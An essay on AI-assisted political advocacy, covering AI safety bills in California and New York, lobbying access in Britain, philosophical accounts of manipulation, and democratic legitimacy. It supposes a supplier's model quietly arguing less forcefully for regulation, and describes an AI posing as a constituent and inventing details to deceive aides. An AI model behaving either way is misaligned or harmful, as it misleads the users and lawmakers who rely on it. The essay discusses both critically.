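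OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed the bill, arguing that it would hold back innovation or discourage companies from releasing models openly. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Wiener dropped a proposed regulator from the bill and softened several penalties, partly in response to Anthropic, which then said that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both chambers passed the bill comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings.

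Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report. The bill required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protected whistleblowers, but left out the most contested parts of SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a similar bill sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it. She signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

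These cases show that a state can pass binding AI safety rules despite industry opposition, but not which tactic was responsible. Between the veto of SB 1047 and the passage of SB 53, the bill became narrower, the governor got his own expert advice and a leading developer offered its full support. Any of these changes could explain why SB 53 became law. The governors' role suggests that advocates can win both chambers and still lose if they neglect the governor. Sending legislators many more letters, however well AI wrote them, would have done little for SB 1047 after it passed the legislature.

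The histories also fit Camp and colleagues' suggestion that expertise matters more while a bill's contents are still open. California's academics and the companies negotiating over RAISE influenced what the laws required, which counting yes votes would not show. In Congress, lawmakers from both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but most bills go no further than introduction.

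### The resources on the other side

ControlAI concentrates on backbench MPs and peers, while AI companies have much more contact with the ministers who control the government's legislative programme. The assessors counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Of these, 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy. Industry voices in that department's meetings outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, all non-industry organisations together had 28, and ControlAI had none.

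This is good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of influence. Ministers have to talk to companies about investment, jobs and government contracts, and a company that meets a minister may not be arguing against regulation. The records also leave out MPs' meetings, contacts with special advisers and informal conversations. The assessors acknowledge these limits. Still, ministers decided what happened to both of Sobel's proposals, and they heard from industry far more often than from anyone who might have defended the proposals.

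García Martínez quotes a count of 299 US federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, only 18 of them for OpenAI. The count is too high as a measure of opposition to AI safety rules, because the larger companies also lobby on tax, competition and privacy.

Companies and investors have also put money into elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. García Martínez, citing The New York Times, reports that they were mobilising up to $200 million across two new super PACs before the 2026 midterm elections. One of these, Leading the Future, has backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

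Supporters of regulation have large donors too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. One figure is the planned total for two committees and the other is a single donation, so they can't be used to reliably compare what each side spent. But they show that the AI industry is divided and that both sides thought elections were worth spending money on.

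Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with more money won only about half the time. But election spending can influence lawmakers who never meet a lobbyist. A state legislator who hears that a committee with $100 million has targeted Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill. This deterrent effect is an inference, and it would be hard to test because nobody records the bills that legislators choose not to write.

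### Research and drafting

AI would probably help safety campaigns most with research and drafting. Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written, which is evidence that ControlAI's supporters in Parliament use such work. García Martínez says parliamentarians' questions forced her team to think about some policy problems for months, and that advisers have to keep up with developments across the field. A language model can summarise new research, prepare answers to likely objections and compare a draft clause with existing law.

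We can only infer how much this would achieve. Suppose ControlAI's three advisers spend a third of their time on research and drafting, and AI halves that time. This would free the equivalent of half a full-time post. At the past rate of 78 signatures from 48 person-months of advisers' work, the extra time would yield about ten more signatures a year, if enough parliamentarians were still willing to meet.

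A better draft would not have saved New Clause 12 or the superintelligence bill, because the government objected to what they would do. Drafting help is more valuable when a minister or governor already wants to legislate but hasn't settled the details. At that stage, an advocacy group could use AI to analyse the government's October clause overnight and suggest a precise improvement. Someone who knows the law would still have to check the result, because House lawyers have found mistakes in AI drafts.

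### Finding receptive lawmakers

García Martínez's experience suggests that party is a poor guide to who will listen in Britain. She noticed larger differences between people with and without a background in computer science, or an interest in problems that countries can't solve alone, such as climate change. Before she meets members, she looks up what they have said in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. AI could search every member's speeches for signs of such a background or interest in an afternoon.

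It is well established that AI can do the search, but its benefit to the campaign is inferred and probably small at the start. Writing to every parliamentarian takes little effort, and ControlAI found that this worked better than choosing likely supporters. Targeting becomes more useful when a vote approaches and a campaign has to find the few undecided members. By then, a conversation with a friendly whip may reveal more than members' speeches.

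### Mobilising real supporters

The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues are direct evidence that AI conversations can get sympathisers to take a small political action. ControlAI has many sympathisers to ask, with about 50,000 of the 200,000 people on its mailing list living in the UK. If AI conversations doubled the number of emails they sent, adding another 10,000, the past rate implies only five to ten more signatures. That rate could fall if MPs suspect that a chatbot wrote the emails and give them less weight.

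A campaign might do better to have AI help supporters prepare for a meeting with their own MP. ControlAI's figures favour meetings, and a constituent has a claim on an MP's time that a lobbyist lacks. This is again an inference, because nobody has tested whether an inexperienced constituent with good notes can brief an MP as convincingly as a professional who has given 140 briefings.

Supporters need to be real for both moral and practical reasons. ControlAI tells parliamentarians that it is being honest about a danger most people haven't noticed. If a journalist found invented constituents in its emails, as the San Francisco Chronicle found misused names in the Bay Area, every signatory would have to explain why they had trusted it. The few signatures that deception might gain are tiny compared with that risk, even for someone who thinks preventing a catastrophe would justify it.

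### Persuading members directly

The only evidence on whether AI could persuade lawmakers directly is indirect, from the trials with the public. These give some grounds for optimism, because people's opinions move easily on unfamiliar issues like superintelligence. But AI's main strength in the trials was the number of facts it produced, and García Martínez advises giving parliamentarians only a few points that they can remember and repeat. If she is right, that strength would be of little use in her meetings.

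She also attributes much of her success to building trust. A colleague taught her to accept when an MP offered to queue for coffee, because refusing would make the advocates look as if they only wanted a signature. An advocacy group's chatbot would presumably struggle to get a meeting, let alone build that kind of trust. AI could still play a sceptical MP while a new adviser practises, though coaching with AI barely helped the elite debaters.

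### When opponents use the same tools

Any forecast that counts only the campaigners' use of AI is too optimistic, because companies opposed to a rule can use it too. If AI let every lobbyist do 50% more research and drafting, a team of three would do the work of 4.5 people, and the 299 company lobbyists would do the work of about 449. The ratio would stay the same, but the gap would grow from 296 people's work to about 444.

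A small group could still gain more from AI than a large company. A company that already has specialists on every clause gains little from another memo, whereas a small group can use AI to answer technical objections it previously couldn't. This is an inference from how unevenly lobbying resources are distributed, and no study has measured it. AI does nothing to close the gap in ministerial meetings or election spending, and the record in Britain suggests that the safety campaign's greater weakness is its lack of access to ministers.

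Safety campaigns also have a problem that campaigns about gas heaters don't, because the companies that supply the best models are among those the rules would regulate. A supplier could train its model to refuse lobbying work, or to argue less forcefully for a ban on superintelligence than against one, and a campaign might not notice. This is possible, since models already respond differently to the same instructions on how to persuade, but it is speculation that any company has weakened its model's arguments for regulation.

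Researchers could check by asking several companies' models for the best case for and against laws such as SB 53, then having readers rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Until someone does, a campaign can compare answers from rival suppliers or use an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models, but that matters little for a two-page brief. Opponents of regulation should make the same checks, because Anthropic, which supplies one of the leading models, has endorsed some of the rules they want to stop.

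## When influence on a lawmaker becomes manipulation

ControlAI has a practical reason to be honest with parliamentarians, because one scandal could make them stop trusting it. But whether a tactic is manipulative doesn't depend on whether anyone finds out.

Philosophers generally contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons to consider, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. A hospital association that shows a senator its figures on ward closures is trying to persuade her, while someone who threatens her family is coercing her. Much campaigning is neither, and philosophers have no agreed test for which of it is manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes problems with every leading definition. The Journal of Practical Ethics has planned two special issues on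 manipulation, starting with a debate between Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, who both published books on it in 2025.

### Three accounts and their problem cases

On one view, manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes you want a drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says these effects are probably much exaggerated and that everyday manipulation rarely works this way.

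Suppose a campaign gives a senator a forged poll showing that 70% of her district supports a bill. She compares it with older polls, thinks about what she owes her voters and decides to vote yes. The campaign clearly manipulated her, even though it didn't bypass her reasoning, which worked well on false information. Widening the definition to cover every influence that isn't a rational argument would make it too broad, because it would also count a graphic film about texting while driving, or a mother telling a committee how her son died, as manipulation. The philosopher Massimo Renzo offers a better definition, in which the manipulator exploits the target's reasoning for his own ends. This fits the forged poll, which works only because the senator cares what her constituents think.

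Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Exploiting a particular person's weaknesses makes manipulation worse, but influence can be manipulative without it. Sometimes only the purpose is hidden. For example, smokers understand roughly why cigarette packets carry frightening pictures. But if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to add the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking, they would rightly feel manipulated, even though smoking is just as dangerous as the pictures suggest.

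This account has trouble with pressure that everyone can see. A lobbyist might tell a legislator every day that the next death on a dangerous road will be her fault, although she has no say over the road. Most people would call this guilt trip manipulative, but nothing about it is hidden. Susser and his co-authors reply that if the legislator can't resist, the lobbyist has coerced her, and if she can, she has simply acted for a bad reason. That reply is consistent, but it excludes guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which are among the most familiar examples of manipulation.

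Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes manipulators as operating three psychological "levers": belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant to the decision, desires match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person away from these ideals as he himself understands them. A lobbyist who frightens a legislator about a danger he considers trivial is therefore manipulating her, but he isn't if the danger frightens him just as much. Similarly, someone who says something false but believes it hasn't lied.

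A problem with this account is that it doesn't count sincere influence as manipulation. A racist who stirs up fears that he shares isn't manipulating anyone, and neither is an advertiser who believes his own misleading advert. Noggle accepts both results and says we can blame the racist for his racism instead. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits the definition with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and rationality. But the definition also makes manipulation hard to prove, because an outsider has to know what the manipulator believed.

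Manipulation is even harder to identify in political messages. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) notes that dozens of people may work on a single advert, and asks whose beliefs decide whether it is manipulative. If AI drafts a campaign's brief, it may contain claims that nobody at the campaign has considered. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) offers a definition that handles this better. It says that manipulators, whether or not they hide their influence, don't care if their method shows people real reasons to do what they want. On this definition, a campaign that uses whatever wording an AI identifies as most persuasive, without checking it, would be manipulative even if nobody there meant to mislead anyone. This is a realistic worry because the methods that made AI more persuasive in trials also made it less accurate.

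In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to extend his account to pressure. He argues that nagging succeeds when the target gives in against her own better judgement, which is a mistake, just as a false belief is. Cohen thinks that no definition can cover every case, and that an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles the clearest examples. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of a tactic is objectionable, and this may help in judging campaigns. With lawmakers, that usually means asking what the campaign has led them to get wrong.

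### Merits, speakers and numbers

A campaign can deceive a lawmaker about the merits of a policy, about who is speaking, or about how many people care. These deceptions can occur separately, as when a forged letter contains an excellent argument or a real constituent repeats a false statistic.

Lawmakers are best protected against deception about a proposal's merits, because aides and opposing lobbyists can catch a false figure. Deception about who is speaking is harder to detect, since a campaign can sign a letter with a real resident's name. A company can also deceive lawmakers in this way by secretly paying for a residents' group.

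A campaign can deceive a lawmaker about how much public support it has, even if every letter is accurate and genuine. Suppose it emails 100,000 residents and 300 of them write to their representative. If the campaign calls these letters a spontaneous outcry, it misleads her, because it asked for them and the other 99,700 people it asked didn't write. It could also mislead her by commissioning five polls and publishing only the most favourable. Letters that took seconds to write can give her a false impression of how strongly people feel.

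Deceiving a lawmaker about who is speaking or how many people share a view also wrongs her constituents. Bad arguments can hurt them too, but invented people are counted in their place. If she believes that 300 invented opponents of a clinic are real, the residents who want the clinic lose influence over their own representative.

### Seven campaign tactics

The table applies the three accounts to seven tactics that AI makes easier. The column on bypassing reason uses the strict version of that account.

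| Tactic | What the lawmaker may get wrong | Bypasses reason? | Hidden influence? | Meant to cause faulty beliefs, desires or emotions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, accurate brief that AI tailored to one member | Usually nothing | No | Only if it exploits a weakness she doesn't know the sender has found | Not if the sender believes in it |
| Letter that a constituent had AI draft and then edited | How much effort it took | No | No | No |
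| Varied text that a supporter sent unread | How many people care, and how much | No | Yes, if the variation hides the campaign | Yes, on the same condition |
| Message in the name of someone who never agreed | Who is speaking and how many people care | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI posing as a constituent in conversation | Who is speaking and how many people care | No | Yes | Yes, if a person intended it |
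| True claims in a volume no office can check | The merits | Arguably | Only if the purpose is hidden | Yes, if the aim is to crowd out what matters |
| Campaign that hides its real reason | Who is speaking, and sometimes the merits | No | Yes | Only if it thinks its stated reasons are bad |

A constituent who edits an AI draft is not manipulating her lawmaker under any of these accounts. The opinion is hers, she has checked that the letter expresses it, and she is no more deceptive than a minister with a speechwriter. The lawmaker's office may overestimate how long she spent on the letter, but she hasn't made any claim about that. She would be responsible, however, if she left in a story about her family that the chatbot had invented.

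Using someone's name without consent counts as manipulation on both the covert-influence account and Noggle's. It doesn't count on the strict version of the bypassing account, and neither did the forged poll, which is a good reason to prefer Renzo's version. Whether AI wrote the message makes no difference. Susser and his co-authors add that manipulation has to succeed. By that standard, the emails about the pipeline were only attempted manipulation, because the commissioners in Forsyth County saw through them. The residents whose names appeared on them still had a complaint. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right, and a person's right to speak for herself is a plausible example.

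An AI that poses as a constituent can deceive more thoroughly than a letter can. It can answer an aide's questions, invent a sick child when the aide sounds sympathetic, and do the same in 50 other offices at once. A campaign that tells an AI to do this is clearly manipulating the lawmaker. The case is less clear if the campaign asked only for more support and the AI invented the constituent by itself. Noggle's 1996 account requires an intention to mislead, and here no person intended to mislead anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible answers, including that technology can manipulate in a looser sense and that its designers are at fault if they took too little care. The second answer, which is close to Klenk's, seems more useful for campaigns, because anyone who sends an AI to talk to legislators can foresee that it might lie and can tell it to identify itself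 as an AI.

The varied text is harder to judge because the supporter did agree to something. If she ticked a box to say she opposed a bill, a letter in her name opposing it states her position correctly, but it shouldn't include reasons she has never thought about. The campaign's reason for varying the wording matters most. If it asked each supporter for her own reasons and had AI write them up, the lawmaker learns something true from the differences between the letters. If it shuffled the sentences so that the office's software wouldn't group the letters, it was trying to make the lawmaker believe that hundreds of people had written independently. In that case the campaign is manipulating the lawmaker, possibly without the supporter's knowledge.

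The accounts differ more over the tailored brief. Suppose AI searches a member's speeches, finds that she used to be a nurse, and opens an accurate brief on hospital funding with the evidence about staffing. Lobbyists have always done this, and she would expect it. Now suppose the AI infers from her late-night posts that she is terrified of losing her seat, and writes the brief to feed that fear. She knows who sent it and what they want, but she couldn't easily know how it works on her, so it is manipulation under the covert account. Under Noggle's account, it is manipulation only if the sender thinks her fear is exaggerated or irrelevant. In trials, tailoring arguments to individuals added little to their effect, so exploiting her fear may gain the sender little.

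A campaign that sends a differently tailored brief to each of 100 members can also contradict itself without any single reader noticing. It can tell rural members that a rule will protect farms and urban members that the same rule will restrain farms. The campaign could guard against this by sending only briefs it would be happy for members to compare, or by following García Martínez's advice to give every party the same message.

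The accounts also disagree about whether a flood of true claims is manipulative. If an aide needs ten minutes to check each of 400 claims, checking them all will take about 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks. If she checks 20 at random and they are all correct, up to about 14% of the claims could still be false, at the usual 95% confidence level. She also can't tell from the sample whether the campaign has left out the most important fact.

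Noggle says that someone can manipulate a person by flooding her with irrelevant information so that she can't concentrate on what is relevant. Campaigners who think all 400 claims are relevant aren't doing this, even if the claims are tiresome to read. The covert account hardly applies to a flood whose purpose is obvious, as it was when Sydney's go-kart operators boasted about the burden on the council. The political theorist Andrew Sabl describes a more troubling combination, in which politicians release huge amounts of information and then supply a slanted summary to make sense of it. AI makes both steps easy. A group that wants to be thorough without doing this can put its main claims and their sources on one page, include the strongest evidence against its position, and put the rest in an appendix.

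### Campaigns that hide their real reason

A gas company whose own concern is lost sales might pay for a campaign about household bills, and the argument about bills could still be sound. This is manipulation under the covert account for the same reason the cigarette warnings are, but under Noggle's account it is manipulation only if the company thinks the argument is bad or irrelevant.

The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes conditions that would guarantee that persuasion is free of manipulation. As Noggle explains, one is that persuaders offer the reasons that convinced them, and another is that they want to reach the truth or a real agreement and would change their own minds if they heard a better argument. The gas company fails the first condition, as does the letter in Nay's experiment, which presented a drug company's request for higher prices as concern for fairness. But a campaign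 that fails Dowding's conditions isn't necessarily manipulative.

A company that hides its motive may not mislead lawmakers much, because they already assume that a drug company, for example, wants to make money. They know less about what an AI safety group ultimately wants. If the group asks for rules on AI and biological weapons, lawmakers may not guess that its main fear is human extinction, so concealing that fear would mislead them more.

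The forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that groups advocating for an AI pause or AI governance should state the risk of extinction openly. It calls concealment dishonest, but most of its argument is about consequences. Suppose advocates persuade lawmakers to regulate AI because chatbots can help people make biological weapons. Companies comply by removing the dangerous information from their training data, then continue building more powerful systems. The advocates then have to explain that they were worried about extinction all along. The lawmakers would have to accept a new danger, forgive the concealment and reopen a law they had passed on the understanding that companies could proceed once they solved the original problem.

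The post also describes two other risks. Governments that hear how powerful AI could be as a weapon may decide to build it themselves. And advocates who argue from fields they don't know well make mistakes that experts notice, as one group did with an implausible story about AI shutting down the internet. The author later added notes saying they had changed their mind and the post no longer fully represented their views.

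One commenter replied that advocates can ask for modest rules, such as safety tests before release, and mention extinction as far as is politically useful. The commenter argued that this would slow development and give advocates experience and contacts for later. The commenter also thought worries about seeming dishonest were unrealistic, because people in politics often say things out of loyalty to their side. Even if this is common, it still misleads a lawmaker who relies on what an advocate tells her.

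Another commenter defended imperfect rules with an illustrative calculation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI becomes dangerous gradually and a 20% chance that it does so suddenly. A strategy with a 50% chance of working in the gradual case and none in the sudden one has a 40% chance overall, while a strategy with a 5% chance in either case has a 5% chance overall. The first strategy remains better unless the chance of the gradual case is below 10%. The calculation is about which strategy to pursue, not how honest to be. The commenter agreed that advocates should talk about extinction. Advocates can ask for a modest rule and openly say that it is a first step.

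The best reply to the forum argument is that members of a coalition normally support the same rule for different reasons. A parents' group may want safety tests because it worries about harm to children, a union because it wants to protect its members' jobs, and an AI safety group because it fears human extinction. Environmentalists and carmakers likewise came to support cleaner petrol for different reasons. Each group can be completely honest about its own reasons without reciting everyone else's. Most laws would be impossible to pass if supporters had to agree on why a rule is good.

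This defends the coalition, but not the AI safety group if it presents the parents' reason as its own. A group that cares about both children and extinction can reasonably start with whichever interests the lawmaker more. It should answer truthfully if she asks why it wants the rule, and it should volunteer the other reason if that affects what she is agreeing to. For example, a lawmaker who supports tests so that safe systems can go on sale needs to know if the group plans to seek a ban on superintelligence whatever the tests show.

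The signatures on ControlAI's statement show that advocates can be candid and still keep lawmakers engaged, but they don't show that candour gets more laws passed than an indirect approach would.

Someone who thinks extinction is likely might still argue that the stakes justify deception. Many philosophers accept that manipulation can be right in an emergency, such as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But the interrogator knows there is a bomb, needs one fact and has run out of honest methods. An advocate is much less certain that deception will lead to a law or that the law will prevent the catastrophe, and still has honest methods available. Opponents who believe regulation would lead to deaths by delaying medical advances could use the same excuse.

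### Whether all lobbying is manipulative

A definition of manipulation that includes every influence other than pure argument is too broad to distinguish a lobbyist who starts with her best evidence from one who invents it. Under that definition, lobbyists manipulate when they choose favourable facts, appeal to emotions or accept a coffee from an MP to build trust, and so does anyone who dresses up for a job interview. Nathaniel Klemp, whose work Noggle describes, calls the middle ground between pure argument and manipulation "strategic persuasion". It falls short of the ideal of open deliberation but has a legitimate place in politics.

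Much lobbying doesn't try to change a lawmaker's mind. When a lobbyist drafts an amendment for an ally, as Hall and Deardorff describe, the lawmaker already wants the result. A campaign that persuades real voters to call a lawmaker changes her situation and gives her a true reason to reconsider. Both activities may favour groups with more money or staff, which is a question of political equality, but neither requires deceiving the lawmaker.

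Cohen, by contrast, thinks much ordinary influence is manipulative, including the small tactics people use to put each other at ease, and that most of this manipulation is harmless. On his view, calling lobbying manipulative wouldn't show that it is wrong. We would still have to ask what a particular lobbyist hid or distorted, and whom it hurt.

### Whether lawmakers can look after themselves

Every day, lawmakers hear from people who want something, and they learn to discount what they hear. In some ways, then, they need less protection than the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that trickery may not be wrong in games and sports, and a minister who bluffs in a negotiation is likewise doing something the other side expects.

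But experience of politics doesn't make lawmakers experts on every subject. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work. One parliamentarian assumed a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Several MPs and their staff said technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, so they may not have been hearing both sides.

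Expertise is even less help in judging who is speaking and how many people share their view. A senator who has spent 20 years on health policy can spot a weak argument about hospitals, but that doesn't help her tell whether the person named on an email sent it. The South Coast regulator's professional staff couldn't tell either.

A lawmaker's skill at resisting manipulation doesn't make the attempt acceptable. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates her, so a lawmaker's independence doesn't show that a campaign has treated her properly. Even if lawmakers accept some trickery as part of the job, their constituents haven't agreed to let strangers speak in their names.

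## Whether AI-assisted campaigns weaken democratic legitimacy

Manipulation wrongs particular people, such as a lawmaker who believes a forged letter or the resident whose name is on it. Legitimacy is a property of the whole process behind a decision, and it gives the losing side a reason to accept the result. A campaign can damage legitimacy without manipulating anyone, and the reverse is also possible.

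Suppose a developer wants a county to rezone some farmland and pays for AI conversations with every voter there. It deceives nobody, since it labels the conversations as AI, checks every fact and says who is paying. But the tenants who would lose their homes can afford only a leaflet. If the county board approves the plan because of the calls it then gets from voters, the tenants may reasonably doubt that they had a fair chance to influence the decision. Now suppose instead that one tenant forges a letter from a neighbour, and the board, which already has 300 genuine letters, votes as it would have voted anyway. She has wronged her neighbour and the board, but everyone has as much reason as before to accept the vote. They would have less reason to accept it if she had forged a thousand letters.

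Legitimacy in this sense is also different from trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that the sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for a belief held because of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. Such a belief can be mistaken. If a forged campaign wins and nobody finds out, people keep trusting a decision that doesn't deserve it. They also lose trust in a fair process if a false rumour spreads that a company invented a county's genuine letters.

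### Equality, deliberation and bargaining

The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that a process is fair when people can see that others are treating them as equals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, he reasons that people's interests matter equally, but that everyone has a fallible and biased understanding of those interests, including their own. He also argues that people have a fundamental interest in seeing that they count as equals. When they disagree about how to run a society they share, they can see this only if each person has an equal say. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano says this is what gives democracy its intrinsic value.

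Niko Kolodny reaches a similar conclusion from an argument about social status. He argues that political decisions involve the use of force, and that people with more power over its use have higher social status than those with less, so citizens can be social equals only if they share political power equally.

Ronald Dworkin objected that people who argue well and are keen to take part will always have more influence in a debate. One answer is that equality requires only an equal opportunity for influence, which people may choose not to use. A resident who stays at home has no complaint against one who spends a week phoning councillors, but tenants do have a complaint against a developer when lack of money limits what they can do.

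Other philosophers care more about the reasons people exchange. Jürgen Habermas held that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it through a legally organised process of discussion. That process connects formal bodies such as legislatures with informal public debate, which he called "wild" because nobody coordinates it. Joshua Cohen wants citizens to justify laws to one another with reasons that everyone can accept. Both standards are hard to meet, since people often still disagree after a long debate. Jane Mansbridge and her colleagues consider the whole "deliberative system", to which different institutions and associations contribute in different ways. Their approach leaves room for a one-sided campaign, provided that other people can answer it.

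By these standards, a thousand reworded copies of a sound argument add nothing to the original. If one campaign's AI writes most of the letters on a subject, the campaign is coordinating the part of the debate that Habermas described as uncoordinated.

Defenders of organised interests, often called pluralists, expect less of citizens. Robert Dahl wrote in 1959 that "the essence of all competitive politics is bribery of the electorate by politicians". In his account, farmers know about farm prices and businesspeople know about corporation tax, and policy comes from bargaining among the groups that represent them. A Good Authority essay calls interest groups inevitable and healthy and recommends more lobbying to offset the power of concentrated interests.

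James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock objected that usually only powerful economic interests manage to organise, because they gain a lot while spreading the cost over everyone else. Suppose a rule costs each of a million households $5 and brings one company $5 million. If a resident values her time at $20 an hour and a letter takes an hour, she would spend $20 worth of time complaining about a $5 loss. If AI cuts the job to five minutes, she would spend about $1.70 worth of time, and she might now bother. AI therefore weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because one letter is still unlikely to change the rule.

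These standards lead to different judgements of the go-kart campaign in Sydney. A pluralist would see a group defending its interests. Someone who cares about equal opportunity would ask whether people with other plans for the car park could have organised as easily. They could have used the same chatbots, but they may not have had a business with a social media following to rally them. A deliberative democrat would value the 3,682 submissions only to the extent that they gave the council reasons it hadn't already heard.

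### Delegates and trustees

The harm also depends on what a representative is supposed to do. Hanna Pitkin distinguished delegates, who defer to their constituents' judgement, from trustees, who use their own. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke held the trustee view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, he argued that a man elected by Bristol became a member of Parliament, not a member of Bristol.

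If a legislator is a delegate, forged letters are false instructions, and she may carry out the wishes of people who don't exist. If she is a trustee, she should treat letters as evidence, so a false count does less damage than it would to a delegate, and a false argument does more. A trustee still can't ignore the count, since Burke himself thought constituents' wishes should have great weight.

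Christiano suggests that citizens should choose society's aims and leave experts to work out how to achieve them. Representatives would then act as delegates on aims and trustees on means. In the dispute over gas heaters, residents would decide how much cleaner air was worth to them, and the regulator would decide whether heat pumps could reach 30% of sales by 2027. On this view, fake letters do the most damage when they misrepresent what people value. Real letters, however, tend to mix values with factual claims. A resident who writes that heat pumps are too expensive is making a factual claim and also saying what she is willing to pay.

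### The case against

Critics can put their argument as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Lawmakers rely on letters, calls and comments as signs of what the public wants.
2. AI lets people with money, or with control of the models, produce as many of these signs as they like.
3. Lawmakers can't correct for this.
4. Therefore, their decisions follow the voice that somebody paid for.

Lawmakers rely on such signs, but mainly on issues that get little attention. Kreps and Kriner, writing for Brookings, say that mail has helped politicians at every level follow public opinion, even with constant polling. In the New Hampshire and Michigan trials, constituent contact changed votes on obscure bills. Once parties have taken sides, far fewer votes are open to influence. The premise is therefore most plausible for county boards, regulators and minor bills, where fewer journalists are watching for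 fakes.

Lawmakers also have good reason to want letters, because a vote counts the same however much the voter cares. The political theorist Sean Ingham includes the intensity of people's preferences in his account of fairness. If he is right, a fair system needs a way to learn how strongly people feel, and letters used to be one way to do that.

The premise about money is only partly true. Faking mass public comment didn't require wealth even before chatbots, since the college student who submitted 7 million net neutrality comments used a simple script. Several companies now offer free text generation, though Schmitz and colleagues note that the most capable AI agents are paid services, which could favour richer users later.

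Money matters more when a campaign has to find real people. At the earlier estimate of $1,650 for 22 calls in one district, covering all 435 US House districts would cost about $720,000, and it would probably take many more calls than that for Congress to notice. A trade association can afford this, but a tenants' group can't. This is a problem for equality, but it isn't the same as inventing public support, because the callers would hold the opinions they expressed. If both sides buy enough calls, lawmakers may not be able to learn anything about public opinion from the balance of calls.

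Lawmakers can correct for AI to some extent. Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools, for example to analyse sentiment in public comments, and in 14 they made it harder to submit something. Schmitz and colleagues expect measures like these to stop most surges. However, stopping a surge is easier than finding out what people think. An authority that dismisses comments in batches saves staff time but doesn't learn what residents want.

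The quickest fixes also create inequality. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. Fees and in-person appointments deter poorer people and those less comfortable with technology, while a company pays the fee or sends an employee. Officials choose these measures because they are quick to introduce, whereas redesigning a service can take years.

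Software that detects AI-written text isn't a good alternative. Kreps and Kriner reported in 2023 that it could reach nearly 90% accuracy. If AI wrote 100 of an office's 1,000 letters, and the software were right 90% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 90 AI letters and 90 written by people, so half the flagged letters would be mistakes. AI use is also the wrong thing to detect, because the software could flag a letter from an immigrant who used a chatbot to improve her English and miss a forgery written without AI.

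RadicalxChange, which campaigns for new ways of taking part in democracy, proposes software that looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. The software would count 10,000 letters with the same message as one view. This would make it pointless to buy large numbers of letters, but it would also treat 10,000 real citizens as one, and anyone who believes in an equal say would want them to count for more. An office that used it would still need a poll to find out how many people held each view.

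The conclusion therefore goes further than the premises allow. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time in Baumgartner and colleagues' study, and the emails for the North Carolina pipeline seem to have backfired. It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that easily produced AI text makes letters less informative, and that officials who respond with fees or other barriers make it harder for some people to be heard. That would weaken legitimacy by Christiano's standard even if no paid campaign ever won.

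### The case in favour

The people who write to lawmakers have never been a representative sample of the public. Supporters of AI-assisted advocacy argue that it reduces the effort that kept many people from writing, and so gives citizens a more equal chance to influence lawmakers.

Schmitz and colleagues describe three such burdens, and AI can reduce each of them. People have to learn the rules, which a chatbot can explain in plain language. They have to follow procedures, and AI can write the formal letter and keep track of the deadline. Dealing with officials can also be upsetting, and AI can spare people from explaining their case again to every new contact. People already want this kind of help, and Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealing with government.

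Evidence from earlier technology suggests that more people take part when taking part becomes easier. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, requests rose by 33%. Online voter registration has consistently increased enrolment. These results don't show whether the extra participants were people officials had previously failed to hear.

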